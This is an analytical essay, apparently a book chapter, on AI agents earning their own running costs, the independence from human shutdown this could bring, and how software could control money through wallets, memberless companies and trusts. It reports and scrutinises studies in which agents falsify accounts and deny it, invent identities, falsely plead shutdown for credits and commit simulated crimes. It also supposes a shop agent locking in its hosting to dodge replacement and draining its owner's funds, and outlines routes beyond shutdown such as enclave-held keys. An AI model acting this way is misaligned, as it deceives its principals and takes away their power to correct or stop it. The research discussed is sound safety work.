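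Long deployments also give an agent time to prepare. In the tests, the agent has a few minutes to respond after learning of the threat. The shop agent could read in March that the owner plans to review suppliers of AI models in June, then sign a two-year hosting contract in April, citing the lower price. The contract would look like an ordinary way to save money, and a test that began with the owner's message in June would miss it.

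## How an AI agent could earn its running costs

The shop agent's two-year hosting contract protects it only while the owner keeps paying. If the agent paid the hosting company out of its own earnings, cancelling the owner's card would not switch it off. Whatever its motives, whether an agent can earn that much depends on its costs and on what customers will pay. In most recorded attempts, agents have earned far less than they needed.

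### The break-even condition

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an agent funds itself when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

over some period, such as a week. Inference is the cost of running the language model, which providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. Tools are the outside services that the agent pays to use, and cloud is the computers and storage that it rents. Transactions are payment fees, and retries are the money it wastes on attempts that fail.

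Whether the agent makes a profit can depend on how often its attempts fail. Suppose the shop agent takes on translation jobs in its spare hours. Each attempt costs it $3, and the customer pays $10 if the work is good enough and nothing otherwise. If customers accept half of its translations, the agent spends $6 for every $10 it earns. If they accept a quarter, it spends $12 for every $10 and loses money. It breaks even when they accept 30%, since 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10.

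This is why the freelance results of 2025 looked discouraging. The Remote Labor Index tested agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as game development and architectural design, and one of the leading systems succeeded at 2.5% of them. At that rate, the translator would spend $120 for every $10 it earned. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 2.5% figure is out of date.

Some narrower work already paid better at the time. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. In some configurations, a current agent costs as little as $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week if it runs continuously. Earnings of $200 a week would cover that cost for as long as they lasted.

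An agent that covers its costs on average can still run out of money during a bad stretch. Suppose an agent ends each day either $10 up or $10 down. If the two are equally likely, it breaks even on average but is certain to run out of money eventually, however large its reserve, a result known as gambler's ruin. If good days come 55% of the time, an agent with $100 in reserve still has a 13% chance of running out at some point, while one with $300 has a chance of about 0.2%. An agent that has to cover its own costs therefore has a reason to build up savings, even if its only goal is to keep translating.

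### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes four levels that an agent might pass through, each of which removes an easy way of stopping it.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using accounts and money from a sponsor | Ending the process or withdrawing its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn and spend enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its host, or closing the account it runs under |
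| 3. Replicating | Set up further copies, so that the loss of one doesn't end the line | Removing copies faster than new ones appear, or cutting off their money |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own methods and code when conditions change | Action by several hosts, platforms or authorities together |

Mona, Luna and Cass all belong at level 1, because people supplied their accounts and their money. An agent at level 2 may have a lot of money and still be easy to stop. Even if the shop agent had saved $50,000, it would shut down when its hosting company closed the account.

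At level 3, a line of copies grows if new copies appear faster than hosting companies remove them, and dies out if they appear more slowly. The break-even condition still applies, because somebody has to pay for each copy. If the copies lose money, the line will shrink once its savings run out, even if nobody removes any.

No single company can easily shut down an agent at level 4, but the agent still needs customers, computers and a way to pay. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests freezing or seizing its funds, watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and, in some settings, requiring proof that a human is present. Freezing funds is harder if the agent keeps them in a cryptocurrency wallet, because whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the funds.

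The developer may also keep some control over the money. If all copies of the agent share a wallet with the developer, the developer can empty it to stop them from paying their bills. Alternatively, each copy may have its own wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that these two arrangements will appear before fully independent wallets, because they make money for the people who build the agents. In the near future, the developer's wish for profit may therefore be a useful safeguard, since it gives the developer a reason to keep some control.

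*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that such agents are possible in the near term because the separate parts already exist. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an agent must find work, do it well, collect payment, buy computing and adapt to new rules. If each of these five goes right in 90% of months, and failures are independent, all five go right in only 59% of months. The paper names reliability over long periods as a central obstacle, along with agents' tendency to break things that already worked when they try to improve themselves.

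### One agent's accounts

The OpenLife project offers an unusually detailed example of an agent trying to earn its running costs. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that the researchers released onto the internet with memory, tools and a limited budget, and it treats an exhausted budget as death. One of them, sami, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and writes a blog, samiopenlife. In its post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, sami puts its budget at $30 a day. It earned about $0.63 a day and spent roughly 47 times that.

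All of the $50 came from one job in the second week, when sami built a bot for a client. After that, according to the post, one publishing platform banned sami's account and another suspended it, both without explanation. A third limited how often sami could post. A marketplace for AI agents rejected every bid it made, and its listing on another brought no work.

Falling prices for AI might seem to solve the problem. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If sami's costs fell at that rate and its revenue stayed at $0.63 a day, the two would meet when

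13ᵗ = 47

where t is the number of years. This gives t = 1.5, or 18 months.

The figures in this calculation are uncertain. The $2,370 is exactly 79 × $30, so it looks like the daily budget multiplied by the number of days rather than a record of what sami spent. Masumori and colleagues instead report a starting balance of $600 and an allowance of $15 a day from 9 May. If each agent had the full $600, sami could have spent only about $1,100 by day 79. They also report that none of their agents earned income outside an assigned task until day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. The earlier $50 may therefore have come from a job the team arranged.

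Using $15 a day and $5 in 85 days, the gap is 255-fold instead of 47-fold, and closing it takes 26 months instead of 18. The difference is small because, when costs fall 13-fold a year, even a tenfold error in the starting figures moves the date by only about 11 months. The assumption that revenue will hold steady is a much bigger risk to the estimate.

### Why cheaper models may not be enough

Sami's competitors can buy the same cheap models, and they will cut their prices to win work. Suppose the revenue from a given amount of work falls g-fold each year. The gap then closes after

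log 47 ÷ log (13 ÷ g) years

If the prices the agent charges stay steady, g is 1 and the agent still takes 18 months to break even. That rises to 2.6 years if prices fall threefold a year, and to 4 years if they fall fivefold. If prices fall as fast as costs, the agent never breaks even, because it still spends $47 for every dollar it earns, even as both amounts shrink.

Prices can't stay below every supplier's costs for long, so some suppliers will cover theirs. These will be the ones that work more cheaply or better than their rivals, and there is no particular reason to expect a typical agent to be among them. If an agent rents a commercial model, its customers can also rent that model themselves, so they will pay the agent more than the model costs only if it adds something, such as a good reputation or convenience.

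Epoch AI's estimate is also for a fixed level of performance. If better models lead customers to expect better work, an agent that saves money by staying at last year's level of performance may lose its customers. The estimate also covers only the cost of using AI models, while an agent must pay transaction fees and buy services whose prices may hardly fall.

However, *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent needn't be profitable in every kind of work or at all times, since one narrow specialism or an occasional good month may be enough. An agent without an owner also has no investors expecting a return, so it could survive on prices that would put an ordinary firm out of business. But this advantage disappears when it competes with agents that a company runs at a loss to attract customers.

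The cost of computing was only one of sami's obstacles, and perhaps not the main one. Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on their own software, which wasn't yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work, and partly on an internet built for humans. The team had to open accounts for the agents because of phone checks and puzzles designed to keep out bots, a barrier that lower computing costs would not remove.

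They also found that a model that is good at solving problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems worth solving for its own survival. This helps to explain why agents can do impressive work for a company that has already found its customers, yet fail in business for themselves.

Early in the project, money was also wasted by waking sami too often. Software woke it every five minutes, and dozens of times a night it went straight back to sleep. Each waking cost a few cents, and together they used up most of the daily budget until the team lengthened the interval.

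OpenLife doesn't show an agent deciding on its own to survive. Masumori and colleagues built it on a platform that came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April, the team removed this instruction and described the agents as artificial life instead. The agents then did far more without anyone messaging them, though the team made other changes around the same time. The team reports that it has so far seen no agent try to seize resources or escape its containment, but people could halt any agent and controlled what it could spend.

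### Agents told to earn or stop

Some developers explicitly tie an agent's survival to money. Conway Research presents its Automaton as an agent that runs, improves and copies itself without a human operator. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, the program checks its wallet balance as well as its tasks, conserves money when the balance is low, and stops running when the balance reaches zero.

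An automaton that looks for income is doing what its developers built it to do, and it may spend less when its balance is low simply because a rule tells it to. It is also less independent than the description suggests. The project's creator has bought servers for Conway Cloud, where automatons can run. An automaton there could pay every bill on time and still stop running if the operator shut down the servers, which is the weakness of level 2.

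In *Asking agents to make money to survive* (Inverted Passion, 2026), Paras Chopra describes testing how models respond to an even blunter demand. He told an agent to make money "by any means necessary" and deposit it in a bitcoin wallet. Every $100 would buy it another million tokens, and if it ran out of tokens it would die. He thought it irresponsible to give such an agent access to the real internet, so he had another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, generate the web pages, emails and other responses the agent received.

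In one run, Chopra told the agent it had 10,000 tokens left. It kept bringing up its shrinking budget, combined several actions into one to save tokens, and dropped plans it didn't have enough tokens to finish. It also kept reminding itself to stay within the law. Near the end, it said it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens" than get rich by cheating verification systems.

In another run, the agent had a million tokens and explored much more widely. It submitted answers to small image-reading jobs for a possible $10 tip, and applied for a $120 spreadsheet job by claiming experience it could not support. When a work platform asked for its real identity, it made up a name, date of birth, address and education. It was still looking for work when it reached the limit of 50 turns.

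Neither agent earned anything, but this isn't very informative, since another language model decided whether the imaginary customers paid. The comparison also doesn't establish that the agent with fewer tokens was more honest, because there was only one run of each and the agent with more tokens had more opportunities to lie. Both agents suspected early on that their world was a simulation. When Chopra added a statement that it was real, the agent in that run became suspicious too. As with the staged shutdowns, it is hard to know whether these agents would act the same way if they believed that real people and real money were involved.

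The threat of dismissal can also affect how an agent reports on other people's money. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated company's accounts. They told each model that it would be dismissed after consecutive losses and that some of its actions might go unwatched. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in each of the next three.

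All four models, which date from 2025, reported the profits correctly in every run. In the third year of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four runs out of five, and Qwen3 did so in two. In many of these runs the model also overwrote the original data. When Lu and colleagues asked about the changes, every model except GLM-4.5 denied altering the data, even after the researchers pointed to the evidence.

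The threat of dismissal was present in good years as well as bad ones, so this part of the experiment compares profits with losses and doesn't test the effect of the threat. A model might also fake a profit even if its job were safe, because it has learned that a loss counts as poor performance. The result is still worrying because the agent reports the figure that determines whether it continues. A self-funding agent that keeps its own books would be in the same position, since it would report whether it had met the break-even condition.

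Lu and colleagues then gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas in which the safe choice might lead to the model's shutdown. They asked each model for a public answer and a hidden "inner" thought. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its inner thoughts. The request itself probably explains much of this gap, since asking a model for thoughts it hides from its users encourages it to write a story about a deceptive machine. Lu and colleagues accept that they cannot establish what a model's real thoughts are.

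In smaller models, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation and strengthened or weakened it while the model answered. The harmful choice became more common when they strengthened the pattern and rarer when they weakened it. This comes closer than the grid-and-key experiment to showing that an internal state causes behaviour. But the pattern might represent a character who clings to life, rather than a goal the model has whichever character it plays.

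### Economies where running costs energy

Other researchers put several agents together in a simulated world and charge them to keep running. The researchers can then watch how agents treat each other when they are short of money, and rerun the simulation under different rules.

The best-known example is Emergence World, which reached a wide audience through Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026). In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues put ten agents in a town with more than 40 locations for 15 days. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and they earned them by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on which of them deserved a grant. The researchers told them in the prompt, in capital letters, that they would die if their energy reached zero. The prompt also stated that they could steal credits,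 though this was illegal and risky.

Akkil and colleagues ran the same town with different models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and none committed a crime, which the researchers defined as a punch, a theft or arson. All ten also survived with Gemini 3 Flash, but Euronews (2026) reports that they committed more than 680 crimes. The agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. Those running on GPT-5-mini committed only two, but they neglected to do what they needed to stay alive and died within a week. In a town that mixed all four models, three agents survived.

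The GPT-5-mini agents were told to survive and had the same prompt and tools as the others, but they still let their energy run out. Surviving in this world took planning and regular work, and an agent won't necessarily do either just because it has been instructed to survive.

The crimes are also weaker evidence of a struggle for survival than the Live Science headline implies. In the mixed town, only 24 of the 237 recorded crimes were thefts, the only kind that directly gained an agent credits. Most of the rest were punches. According to the prompt, agents could restore their "influence" by asserting dominance through physical contact, including punching, even though violence was a crime. Setting fire to a building did not recharge any agent's energy.

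The clearest attempts to get resources dishonestly came from the town of Claude agents, which had no recorded crimes. Akkil and colleagues found 18 cases in which a Claude agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down without help, while the records showed that it had credits to spend. This shows that an agent may try to raise money by falsely claiming that it faces shutdown, but the agents' prompt threatened them with death, so their begging doesn't show that the wish to survive arose by itself. The figures come from one representative run of each world, and the models were cheaper versions rather than their makers' best.

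Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tied the cost of survival more directly to the cost of running a model. They gave five small language models exam questions to answer for energy, and charged them for every token that they generated, according to the formula

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √size

where size is the number of the model's weights, in billions. An answer of 3,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 about 90 units and a model of size 9 about 135. The prompt made survival the agents' main motivation and added the aim of maximising either their own energy or the group's.

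When each agent worked for itself, the three smaller models earned between 1.13 and 1.42 units for every unit they spent. The two larger ones earned 0.55 and 0.38, and ran out of energy in every run. They faced a higher charge per token and also wrote more. When Hansen and colleagues removed the charge for size, which lowered the charge per token for all five models, each earned enough to cover what it spent. An agent that has to fund its own computation may therefore do better with a smaller model than with a larger one, unless the larger one can do work that pays much more.

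When the aim was to maximise the group's energy, the smaller models gave away much of what they earned to revive the larger ones, which soon ran out of energy again. Under this aim, no agent earned enough to cover its running costs, and two of the smaller models sometimes ran out too. These agents therefore reduced their chances of survival for a shared goal, although their prompt put survival first. In another version of the experiment, agents could spend a little energy to sabotage a job so that it paid nothing. Only one of the five did so, four times in total, and only when the agents were competing.

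All of these prompts mentioned survival, which makes it hard to say what the agents would have done without the suggestion. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested this by removing the instruction to survive and changing nothing else. They built 24 worlds, each with six agents running on models from the GPT or DeepSeek families. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus 0.08 for each call to its model. Only three jobs were available each day, all cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. An agent whose energy reached zero was eliminated.

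In the 12 main worlds, the agents earned 944 units from their work, roughly a quarter of what they spent. Their daily charges and model calls came to about 3,840 units at the stated prices. They lasted 11 days on average, about three days longer than their starting energy alone would have allowed.

The agents also helped each other. Agents in the main worlds made 86 transfers of energy, and 34 of these went to an agent that did not have enough energy to cover the next day's charge. In 30 of those cases, the recipient was still running after that charge. Some transfers were loans, and some agents promised jobs in return for votes. In an earlier world without jobs, agents could send each other energy but never did.

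In half of the main worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the jobs. In the other half, they held the same elections, but software assigned the jobs at random. Giving leaders control over jobs made the agents' energy and access to work more unequal, partly because leaders gave themselves more jobs. It also reduced the number of days on which jobs went to nobody and shortened the longest periods an agent went without work.

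In the four worlds without the sentence about survival, agents helped others through a shortage about as often as before, and all of them still eventually ran out of energy. But when Zhang and Shang let agents continue with no energy, transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matching worlds. The agents evidently responded to the consequences of running out of energy without needing to be told to care about them.

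This is the best evidence in these experiments that agents will act to keep themselves or others running without being told to survive. It doesn't show that they valued survival for its own sake, because they also needed energy to work and vote. Much of the behaviour also kept other agents running but left the giver worse off, which an instinct for self-preservation doesn't easily explain.

Agents also competed for resources when survival was not at stake. In the four worlds where energy did not affect survival, every agent lasted the full 25 days, yet they held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises about who would get jobs. The longest time an agent went without work was nearly four days longer than in the matching worlds. An agent may try to control resources even when nothing threatens its existence, and even where nobody has set up an economy. A team affiliated with the Chinese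 company Alibaba, for example, has reported that an agent began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked.

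## How software can control property it does not legally own

An agent that mines cryptocurrency may be able to spend the coins, but no court would currently recognize the agent as the owner. Ownership is a claim that courts will enforce against other people, while control is the practical ability to use or transfer something. A thief controls a stolen car without owning it, and an heir may own the contents of a safe they cannot open.

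Suppose the shop has $8,000 in the bank and the agent has the password. Legally, the balance is a debt the bank owes the shop's owner. If the agent sends the whole sum to a hosting company on Friday night, the owner will still have a legal claim on Saturday, but the account will be empty. The value of that claim depends on who can stop or reverse the payment, which depends on how the agent came to control the money.

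A human can hold a bank account while software decides every payment, and software can also hold a cryptographic key itself. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), however, describes current agents as unable to own assets because a human intermediary always holds the legal identity, the bank account or the key.

### Access to someone else's account

The shop agent and Luna both have the simplest arrangement. A person or company opens a bank or brokerage account in its own name and gives the software a card, a password or another way to send instructions. The account holder remains the owner and is usually bound by what the software does within that access. If the shop agent orders 30 litres of milk, the supplier can demand payment from the shop.

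The account holder can withdraw the agent's access within minutes, and the bank can freeze the account if it suspects fraud or a court orders it to. Recovering money is harder. Banks can often reverse a card payment but seldom a completed transfer. If the hosting company has already provided the service the agent bought, the owner may have no claim against it.

If every human involved disappeared, the agent could keep spending until somebody told the bank. Under ordinary agency law, the owner's death ends the authority the owner gave, but the bank's computers would still accept the password. Once the bank has been told, the balance goes to the heirs, or eventually to the state if there are none. An agent that favours staying in operation would therefore have a reason to keep the account looking normal.

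### A wallet whose key the software holds

Software that has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, because the network checks only for a valid signature made with that key, whereas a bank checks who is giving the instruction. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that nobody can disable such a wallet at the network level. Some companies that sell access to language models or rent out computers already accept cryptocurrency, so an agent with a key can pay them without a bank.

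Holding the key to a wallet doesn't make the agent the owner of the money in it. If the agent moves the shop's $8,000 into a wallet, the shop has the same right to the money as if an employee had taken it. Ownership is less clear when the agent earned the money, but the owner is probably the person or company that deployed the agent. The main difficulty is enforcement, because a court can jail a thief who refuses an order to hand over a key, but it can't compel software this way.

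Other people can still intervene. The companies that issue dollar-backed tokens such as USDC can freeze them at a particular address, although nobody can do this with bitcoin. An exchange can refuse to convert the coins into dollars. Whoever runs the agent's server can often copy the key from the machine's memory and empty the wallet.

Xu's proposed design would make that copying much harder. It runs agents inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that let outsiders verify that a key has stayed secret. The operator could still turn the machine off, but if the only copy of the key is inside, that might leave no one able to access the money. An owner who wanted the $8,000 back might therefore hesitate to stop the agent that took it.

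With no humans left, the agent could continue for as long as it could pay for computing and its hosting provider kept operating. If it stopped and nobody else had the key, the coins would remain on the public record, but nobody could spend them.

### A company without members

A wallet doesn't enable software to sign a lease or defend a lawsuit. A company can do both, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that US law already allows software to run one without any human in charge. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners are called members, and they have wide freedom to write its internal rules, known as the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

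1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company without members.

The company then legally owns its assets, the software makes the company's decisions, and no human has the right to overrule the software from inside the company. This lets the software act through a legal person without being one itself. The software needn't be very intelligent, and one of Bayern's examples is a service that brokers cloud storage. He suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to respond to lawsuits, because a company that doesn't respond can lose by default.

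Customers can still sue the company, regulators can restrict what it does, banks can freeze its accounts, and the state can bring proceedings to dissolve it.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that a separate section of the statute lets some companies continue after losing all their members, and that a general definition can't override that section.

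Other statutes give Bayern more support. A model law that several states have adopted requires a company to dissolve after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change this period. Virginia allows a company to start without members and sets no default time limit. Even a dissolved company can own property and go to court while someone winds up its affairs, which may take years.

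If courts insisted on members, a founder could supply members who had no real power. Two LLCs could each become a member of the other, and the founder could then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 scattered people a small sum to become members, and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If 20 had promised to vote no, at most 980 could agree, and the software would stay in charge. Bayern thinks four sympathetic people and a unanimity rule would probably be enough.

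He adds that only one state would have to accept such a structure, because other states apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

### Banks, registries and courts

Bayern makes a strong case that the statutory definitions don't rule out a company without members. But a company must also deal with institutions that look for a human in control. Under a US rule that took effect in 2018, a bank opening an account for a company must generally identify a human with significant responsibility for managing the company, as well as any human who owns a quarter or more of it. If two companies wholly own each other, the bank will find no human owner. If software also manages both, the bank has good reason to refuse them accounts.

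British law creates an obstacle even earlier, because the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. Since November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity with Companies House.

Bayern points out that operating agreements are private and that a founder could invent a member. This might work for a while, but lying to a bank or a registry can be a crime, and prosecutors would have a human to charge. Using real members with no power would avoid that lie, but the bank would still ask who manages the company.

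Court decisions are harder to predict. Bayern imagines a robot whose company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. He asks what legal wrong they have suffered, and what good returning the house to the seller would do. This is a good argument against reversing the sale, but a court that objected to the company could leave the sale in place and order the company to dissolve. It could appoint someone to sell the house and pay the company's debts. It would then have to decide who gets any money left over, since the company has no members to receive it.

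Bayern also notes that courts rarely dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked. Courts don't want to destroy a productive business or take sides between owners who are equally to blame. They could also spare a useful company run by software for the first reason, but the second doesn't apply when there are no owners.

If every human connected with the company disappeared, it could continue only while the software filed the required reports, paid the state's fees and found someone to respond to lawsuits. States commonly dissolve companies that stop filing and paying. A competent agent might manage these tasks, but a single missed notice could start the process of closing the company down.

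### Trusts and foundations

In a trust, a person or company called the trustee legally owns the property and must use it for the benefit of others or, in some cases, for a stated purpose. An AI system can't be an ordinary beneficiary because it has no legal rights to enforce, so a trust for an AI project would have to name human beneficiaries or a purpose that local law accepts, such as maintaining the system for research. A foundation usually owns its assets itself and has no shareholders. Its board runs it according to its written aims.

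The founding documents can require the trustee or the board to consult the software and pay its running costs. But trustees and board members normally remain responsible for their decisions, and can't excuse a reckless investment by saying that the software recommended it. A court can freeze the assets or remove a trustee who misuses them.

If all the trustees died, a court could appoint new ones, so the trust would normally continue. A trust therefore protects the project against accidents better than a wallet does, but leaves it more open to human intervention. Xu observes that agents incorporated through shell companies or trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. Bayern's company is designed to remove that dependence.

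### A person who follows the software's advice

Software can also control property without any access to it. If the shop's owner approves all the agent's recommended orders without reading them, the agent decides what the shop buys, just as it would if it held the payment card. The owner is still the legal owner and can stop approving orders at any time. The bank sees only a customer spending their own money, so it has no reason to intervene.

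This control lasts only as long as the person trusts the software or isn't paying attention. It ends immediately if the person disappears, because the software has no password or key of its own. But it is hard to prohibit, since people are free to take bad advice about their own money.

### The case of Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot sometimes called the first AI millionaire, gained influence over money mostly by persuading people. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on an openly available language model, and it posts on X. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024.

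That October, an anonymous developer launched a cryptocurrency token called GOAT, inspired by Truth Terminal's posts. The bot promoted the token, people donated tokens to its wallet, and GOAT's market value rose above $400 million. The bot became a millionaire on 20 October, according to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024).

The bot couldn't spend this money. *Truth Terminal*, an entry in the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki, explains that the bot could only generate text and memes, and quotes Ayrey's statement that the wallet "is managed by me". He promised to transfer the wallet to "a legal entity (trust or similar)" and to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them.

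Truth Terminal had posted that it had no autonomy because it had no wallet. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, then asked whether it wanted a wallet that it controlled. The bot replied by asking what species Russell was, possibly referring to Armstrong's dog, and the price of a token named Russell rose sharply.

All Global News' *Truth Terminal* describes stricter controls, under which both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council had to approve any withdrawal. Humans controlled the money in both this account and Ayrey's. The two don't necessarily conflict, because the council's approval applied to a wallet created for Andreessen's bitcoin, while the GOAT tokens were on a different network.

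In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey says that Truth Terminal's humour persuaded him to act on its behalf. He recalls the bot saying that it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off. Such an appeal could help keep a system running even if it had no access to money. But Ayrey also says that he selects among the bot's possible continuations, so it is hard to separate their influence on each other. He thinks that people who talk to such systems often don't realise they are talking to "a mirror of sorts".

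According to IQ.wiki, existing law treated the bot's growing holdings as Ayrey's personal property, which raised tax questions. Pandey reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that a review found him legally responsible for the bot's wallet, intellectual property and general management. People who thought they were giving money to a machine were legally giving it to its creator. If Ayrey had died or gone bankrupt, his heirs or creditors could presumably have claimed the tokens.

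Ayrey responded by setting up the Truth Terminal Foundation to manage the wallets, the intellectual property and decisions about the project. The foundation can hire staff and buy computer chips. In January 2025, Ayrey announced a private deal to sell 15 million units of another token, Fartcoin. According to IQ.wiki, the proceeds could go towards buying more GOAT. CryptoRank reports that the wallet still held more than $7 million worth of Fartcoin after the sale.

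A foundation that owns the assets can protect the project from Ayrey's death or debts, and the foundation can continue without him if other people are able to run it. This arrangement doesn't make the bot the owner or give it a key. Ayrey said his aim for 2025 was to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity", but IQ.wiki describes the foundation as still exploring legal frameworks for eventual self-governance.

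### What the law says about AI personhood

US, British and EU law don't recognise AI systems as legal persons. At least three US states have explicitly ruled it out: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, which suggests that legislators were also thinking about campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025 and carried into the 2026 session, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning or controlling property and from serving as company officers.

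In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales described legal personality for AI as a radical option that might help where an AI system causes harm and no human is liable. The commission made no recommendation and doubted that current systems were advanced enough to justify the change.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most sophisticated robots should eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the people and companies that develop, supply and use these systems.

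A ban on AI personhood prevents an AI system from owning property, but doesn't by itself prevent it from controlling property. In Bayern's structure, the company is the legal person, and it uses the software. Utah's law forbids public bodies from recognising an AI as a person, so a Utah court might treat a company without members as an attempt to get round the ban. But the law doesn't directly address such companies, and the founder could set up the company in Virginia instead. The ban also has no effect on a cryptocurrency network, which will accept a valid signature from software in any state.

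A ban stops an agent from claiming the shop's money in court, so the owner will win any dispute with the agent over who owns the $8,000. But this is of little use if the only key to the wallet is inside the agent.

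## What long horizons do to the ownership of wealth

An agent with the only key to an $8,000 wallet has almost no influence on an economy. It would gain some if it invested the money and spent very little of the return for centuries. Its share of all wealth would grow as long as it saved more than other owners. Economists have studied this process since the 1920s, in models where the owners are households that differ in patience. The models also apply to any other holder, meaning anyone or anything that controls a fund and decides each year how much of it to spend.

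### Ramsey's conjecture

Frank Ramsey (1928) ended *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, a paper on how much a country should save, by imagining families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. He concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". The improvident end up at that level because they borrow until they can barely live on what is left after paying the interest.

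The reasoning starts from the discount factor. A holder with a discount factor of 0.99 values a benefit next year at 99% of the same benefit now, so it will put off spending a dollar only if it gets back at least 1/0.99 dollars next year. That requires an interest rate of 1.01%. A holder with a factor of 0.96 requires 4.17%. Whenever the rate is above 1.01%, the first holder goes on saving. Its savings pay for more machines, each extra machine adds less to output than the last, and the interest rate falls. The economy can come to rest only when

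1 + r = 1/(highest discount factor)

where r is the interest rate after allowing for wear and tear. At that rate the most patient holder is content to keep its capital as it is, and everyone else would rather spend theirs, so they have none left.

This describes where an economy could rest, but not whether it gets there. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does in a model with these assumptions:

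- There is a fixed number of households, which live for ever and all supply the same amount of labour.
- They correctly foresee all future wages and interest rates.
- Nobody can borrow.
- One household is more patient than all the others, with no tie for first place.
- Extra capital always adds to output, but by less and less.
- Time runs continuously, rather than in separate periods such as years.

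Under these assumptions, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time and keeps it from then on. This is true even if it starts with nothing, because it can save from its wages.

If a household owns some capital and follows its best plan, the value it places on an extra dollar of spending changes each year at a rate equal to its discount rate minus the interest rate. Two households face the same interest rate, so the extra dollar becomes steadily more valuable to the impatient one relative to the patient one. Since a dollar is worth more to someone who is spending less, the impatient household's spending must fall towards zero for as long as it owns capital. But it also earns a wage, and spending almost nothing would mean saving nearly all of that wage for ever, which makes no sense. So it must run out of capital at some point.

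It is harder to prove that an impatient household never builds up capital again, and this part of the result fails if the model divides time into separate periods. Wages and interest rates may then rise and fall forever, and impatient households may repeatedly regain some capital. Mitra and Sorger cite an example in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. The tendency for capital to move to patient households is well established in this kind of model, but the claim that they end up owning all of it depends on how the model treats time.

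The other households in the model still have their wages to live on. They would do much worse if they could borrow freely against those wages. Mitra and Sorger report a 1982 proof by Truman Bewley that, with unrestricted borrowing, the spending of everyone but the most patient household falls to zero after a finite time.

### How long it would take

"Some finite time" could mean 50 years or 50,000. A simpler case gives actual numbers. Suppose holders have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their spending adds the same amount to their satisfaction whether they start from $1,000 or $1 million. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, use the fact that such a holder invests a share of its wealth equal to its discount factor, β, and spends the rest. So

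next year's wealth = β × (1 + return) × this year's wealth

Now suppose that one holder has a discount factor of 0.99 and starts with 0.1% of all wealth. Everyone else has a factor of 0.96, and all income comes from investments. If returns are equal, the patient holder gains on the others by a factor of 0.99/0.96, or about 1.031, each year. The others start with 999 times as much, so the patient holder reaches half of all wealth when

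1.03125ᵗ = 999

which gives t = 224 years. If the patient holder also earns 7% a year while the others earn 5%, the time falls to 139 years.

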